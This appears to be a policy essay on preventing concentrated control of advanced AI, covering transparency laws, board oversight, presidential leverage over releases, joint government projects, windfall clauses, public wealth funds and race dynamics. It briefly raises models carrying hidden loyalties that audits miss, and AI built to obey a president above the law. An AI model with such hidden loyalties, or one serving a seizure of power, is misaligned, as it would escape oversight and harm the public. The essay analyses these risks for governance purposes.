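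AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But none of the main duties in these laws requires developers to prove whom their models obey. A model's hidden loyalty could go unreported until it caused an incident, unless an auditor looked for it or an employee exposed it.

Legal protection makes it safer for employees to speak out, but it works only while some employees know what is happening. A company whose AI systems did most of the research might have only a few dozen who do. Auditors would then need tamper-proof records of how the AI systems were trained and their own AI tools to search those records, and they would have to trust that the audited company had not built the tools.

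Companies can also set up internal checks. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg argues that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. But he can outvote all the other shareholders, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

### When oversight strengthens a president

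A government that can stop a dangerous release can use the same power for other ends, which could weaken AI companies without giving the public more power. For example, a president might want military AI that puts presidential orders above the law. Developers could all refuse if the president had no control over releases. But if the president could delay any new model on safety grounds, a developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute couldn't afford to refuse for long. Outsiders would have trouble proving coercion if the safety criteria were secret, as they are in the American framework of 2026.

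A proposal in Zuckerberg's essay would create a milder version of the problem. To avoid delays, he wants developers to give the government copies of new models that are still in training, and to provide engineers to help use them. Security agencies could then repair critical systems before the public got the finished model. But, like the one person with a superintelligent lawyer, the executive branch would have an advantage, because it would regularly have better AI than the courts, the legislature and the opposition.

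Congress could require that its own investigators and the courts get each model on the same day as the security agencies. They could then check the government's legal arguments, search its records for abuses and test the systems it planned to buy. More copies would give spies more places to steal from, and a legislature that relied on one supplier could lose access in a dispute or get advice from a model with a hidden loyalty. Buying from two or three competing developers would reduce the dangers of relying on one supplier, but not the danger of theft.

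Moving the power to delay a release outside the president's control would also help. An independent agency could apply published criteria, and a court would have to approve any delay beyond a short deadline. State regulators already provide some separation, because a president can't dismiss a governor. This may not last. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), and Congress could override state laws.

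### One project under several governments

Several governments could build the most advanced AI together and share control of it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a person can, also set off a large intelligence explosion. By default, the project's governing board would decide what aims to give its systems, and so would also control the superintelligence that followed. Unless others acted quickly, the board could become a world government without anyone having planned one.

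Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government by accident, because its own government would probably take it over first. That government would then be running a project it had set up in haste and without partners. Forethought therefore argues that the possibility of an accidental world government makes it more desirable for governments to start a joint project early. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

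The note argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a project open to every country, which the United States would be unlikely to join. Support for authoritarian rule is also lower in the countries most likely to join a coalition. There, 31% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64% across a survey of 24 countries. Each country's votes would be set roughly in proportion to its population and then fixed, so that no country could gain votes by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack.

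The founding agreement would also expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a new one. The satellite organisation Intelsat began this way in 1964 and adopted permanent rules in 1973. Intelsat's members still needed one another when they renegotiated, but whoever physically controlled an AI project's data centres might no longer need anyone else. A coalition would have to solve this in advance, for instance by keeping parts of the weights in different countries or by training the systems to stop work when the agreement expired.

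A joint project gives more governments a share of control by creating a single system more powerful than any of them. If one company's safeguards fail today, others can still respond, but if the joint project's controls failed, there might be no rival strong enough to do so. Forethought describes its conclusions as weakly held and does not claim that such a project would be desirable all things considered.

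### A share of the windfall

The money AI makes is easier to divide than control over AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The larger a company's profits were relative to world output, the larger the share it would donate. If world output were $200 trillion, for example, a company with a profit of $10 trillion (5% of output) would donate a larger share of its profit than a company with a profit of $1 trillion (0.5%).

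| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | The company's profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0.2 trillion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.8 trillion | $18 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay about $1.62 trillion, or 16% of its profits. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about $200 per person. If its profits reached 30% of world output, it would pay $23.6 trillion, or nearly $3,000 per person, and keep $36 trillion.

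Companies might sign because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060 would give up about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The expected cost rises as the profits become more likely, so companies have less reason to sign now than in 2019.

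An advantage of taxes is that elected governments would decide how to spend the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But a tax normally benefits the country that collects it, while a windfall clause could pay people anywhere. A tax on capital would also slow the growth of large fortunes. If capital earned 20% a year, an owner who reinvested everything would be 237 times as rich after 30 years. An annual tax of 5% on the total would cut this to 51 times. However, if only one country imposed such a tax, companies might build their next factories elsewhere. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* suggests taxing exceptional monopoly profits rather than productive investment, and putting the proceeds of AI into a permanent British fund like Norway's oil fund.

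In the United States, proposals for a public fund have come from both parties and from the industry. Under Altman's plan, six large AI companies would give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion, according to *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke). If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their value rose 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold a 50% stake in the major AI companies, worth $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). If that fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820 annually.

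Most Americans in a July 2026 poll supported making AI companies hand over half their stock to a wealth fund (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study a similar fund (*PM*). In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk said he intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX (Mint, *Safety net cue*). These commitments are voluntary and small compared with the fortunes that full automation might create.

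### Income without control

A citizen who owns shares doesn't necessarily have any influence over the company. Suppose that a public fund owns 50% of an AI company's shares, the founder owns 15%, and other investors own 35%. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founder has

(15 × 10)/(15 × 10 + 50 + 35) ≈ 64%

of the votes, and the fund has 21%. Citizens would receive half of the dividends, but the founder could decide whether to pay any, what to train the models to do and whom to sell them to.

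People who depend on such payments are in much the same position as the subjects of the twelve benevolent rulers. Unlike workers, who can strike, people who live on dividends have nothing to withhold. They would need courts that could enforce the payments against the company, which might be harder the larger the windfall. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that a company with windfall profits might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

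Giving the public fund full voting rights would solve part of this problem, but someone would have to cast the votes. If the president appointed the fund's managers, a 50% stake could give the president control of every major AI company at once. A government that relied on these companies' profits would also lose money whenever it regulated them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. The fund would be harder to capture if several institutions chose its trustees for long, fixed terms. Even without voting rights, the money could do a lot of good, since people with savings can afford to lose a job, hire a lawyer or support an opposition party.

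### More developers or a safer race?

Keeping several developers at the frontier makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. Cotra warns that it also leaves them less time to work on alignment and control. Bova and colleagues illustrate the problem with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race. Each developer chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

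Suppose that the developers know one another's capabilities. If the best is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses a safety level of

Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. Here e measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. A leader with a comfortable margin can afford to be careful. If the capabilities of n developers are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, the average risk of disaster is therefore

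1 − 1/(n + 1),

or 67% with two developers and 83% with five.

A windfall clause would reduce e, because the losers would get some benefit from the winner's profits. If companies valued donated money half as much as their own, a promise by every developer to donate two-thirds of the prize would halve e. The risk with five developers would then fall to 67%, the same as with two developers and no clause. The model assumes that safety always slows developers down and that a disaster destroys everything of value, so these percentages are not forecasts. Still, sharing proceeds could offset some of the danger of having more developers. This works if companies are racing for money, but a government that fears conquest would not feel much safer if its rival promised to share the profits.

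If more developers have dangerous models, there are also more chances for someone to steal, leak or misuse one. This objection applies most strongly to open weights, somewhat less to Cotra's rule on internal models, and hardly at all to audits, protection for whistleblowers or systems that refuse illegal orders. A country could therefore let only a few closely inspected developers train the most dangerous models, while giving many institutions the right to examine those models, use them and go to court over them. This would still leave a small group of companies that a government could take over, so its safety would depend on the courts and legislatures.

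Slowing AI development would ease the conflict between competition and safety, because a lead of a few months would matter less and every developer would have longer to test its systems. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Altman worries that people frightened of AI will give up too much liberty for safety. An international body that could inspect every large data centre and order it to slow down would itself have considerable power, and governments would have to decide who could overrule it.
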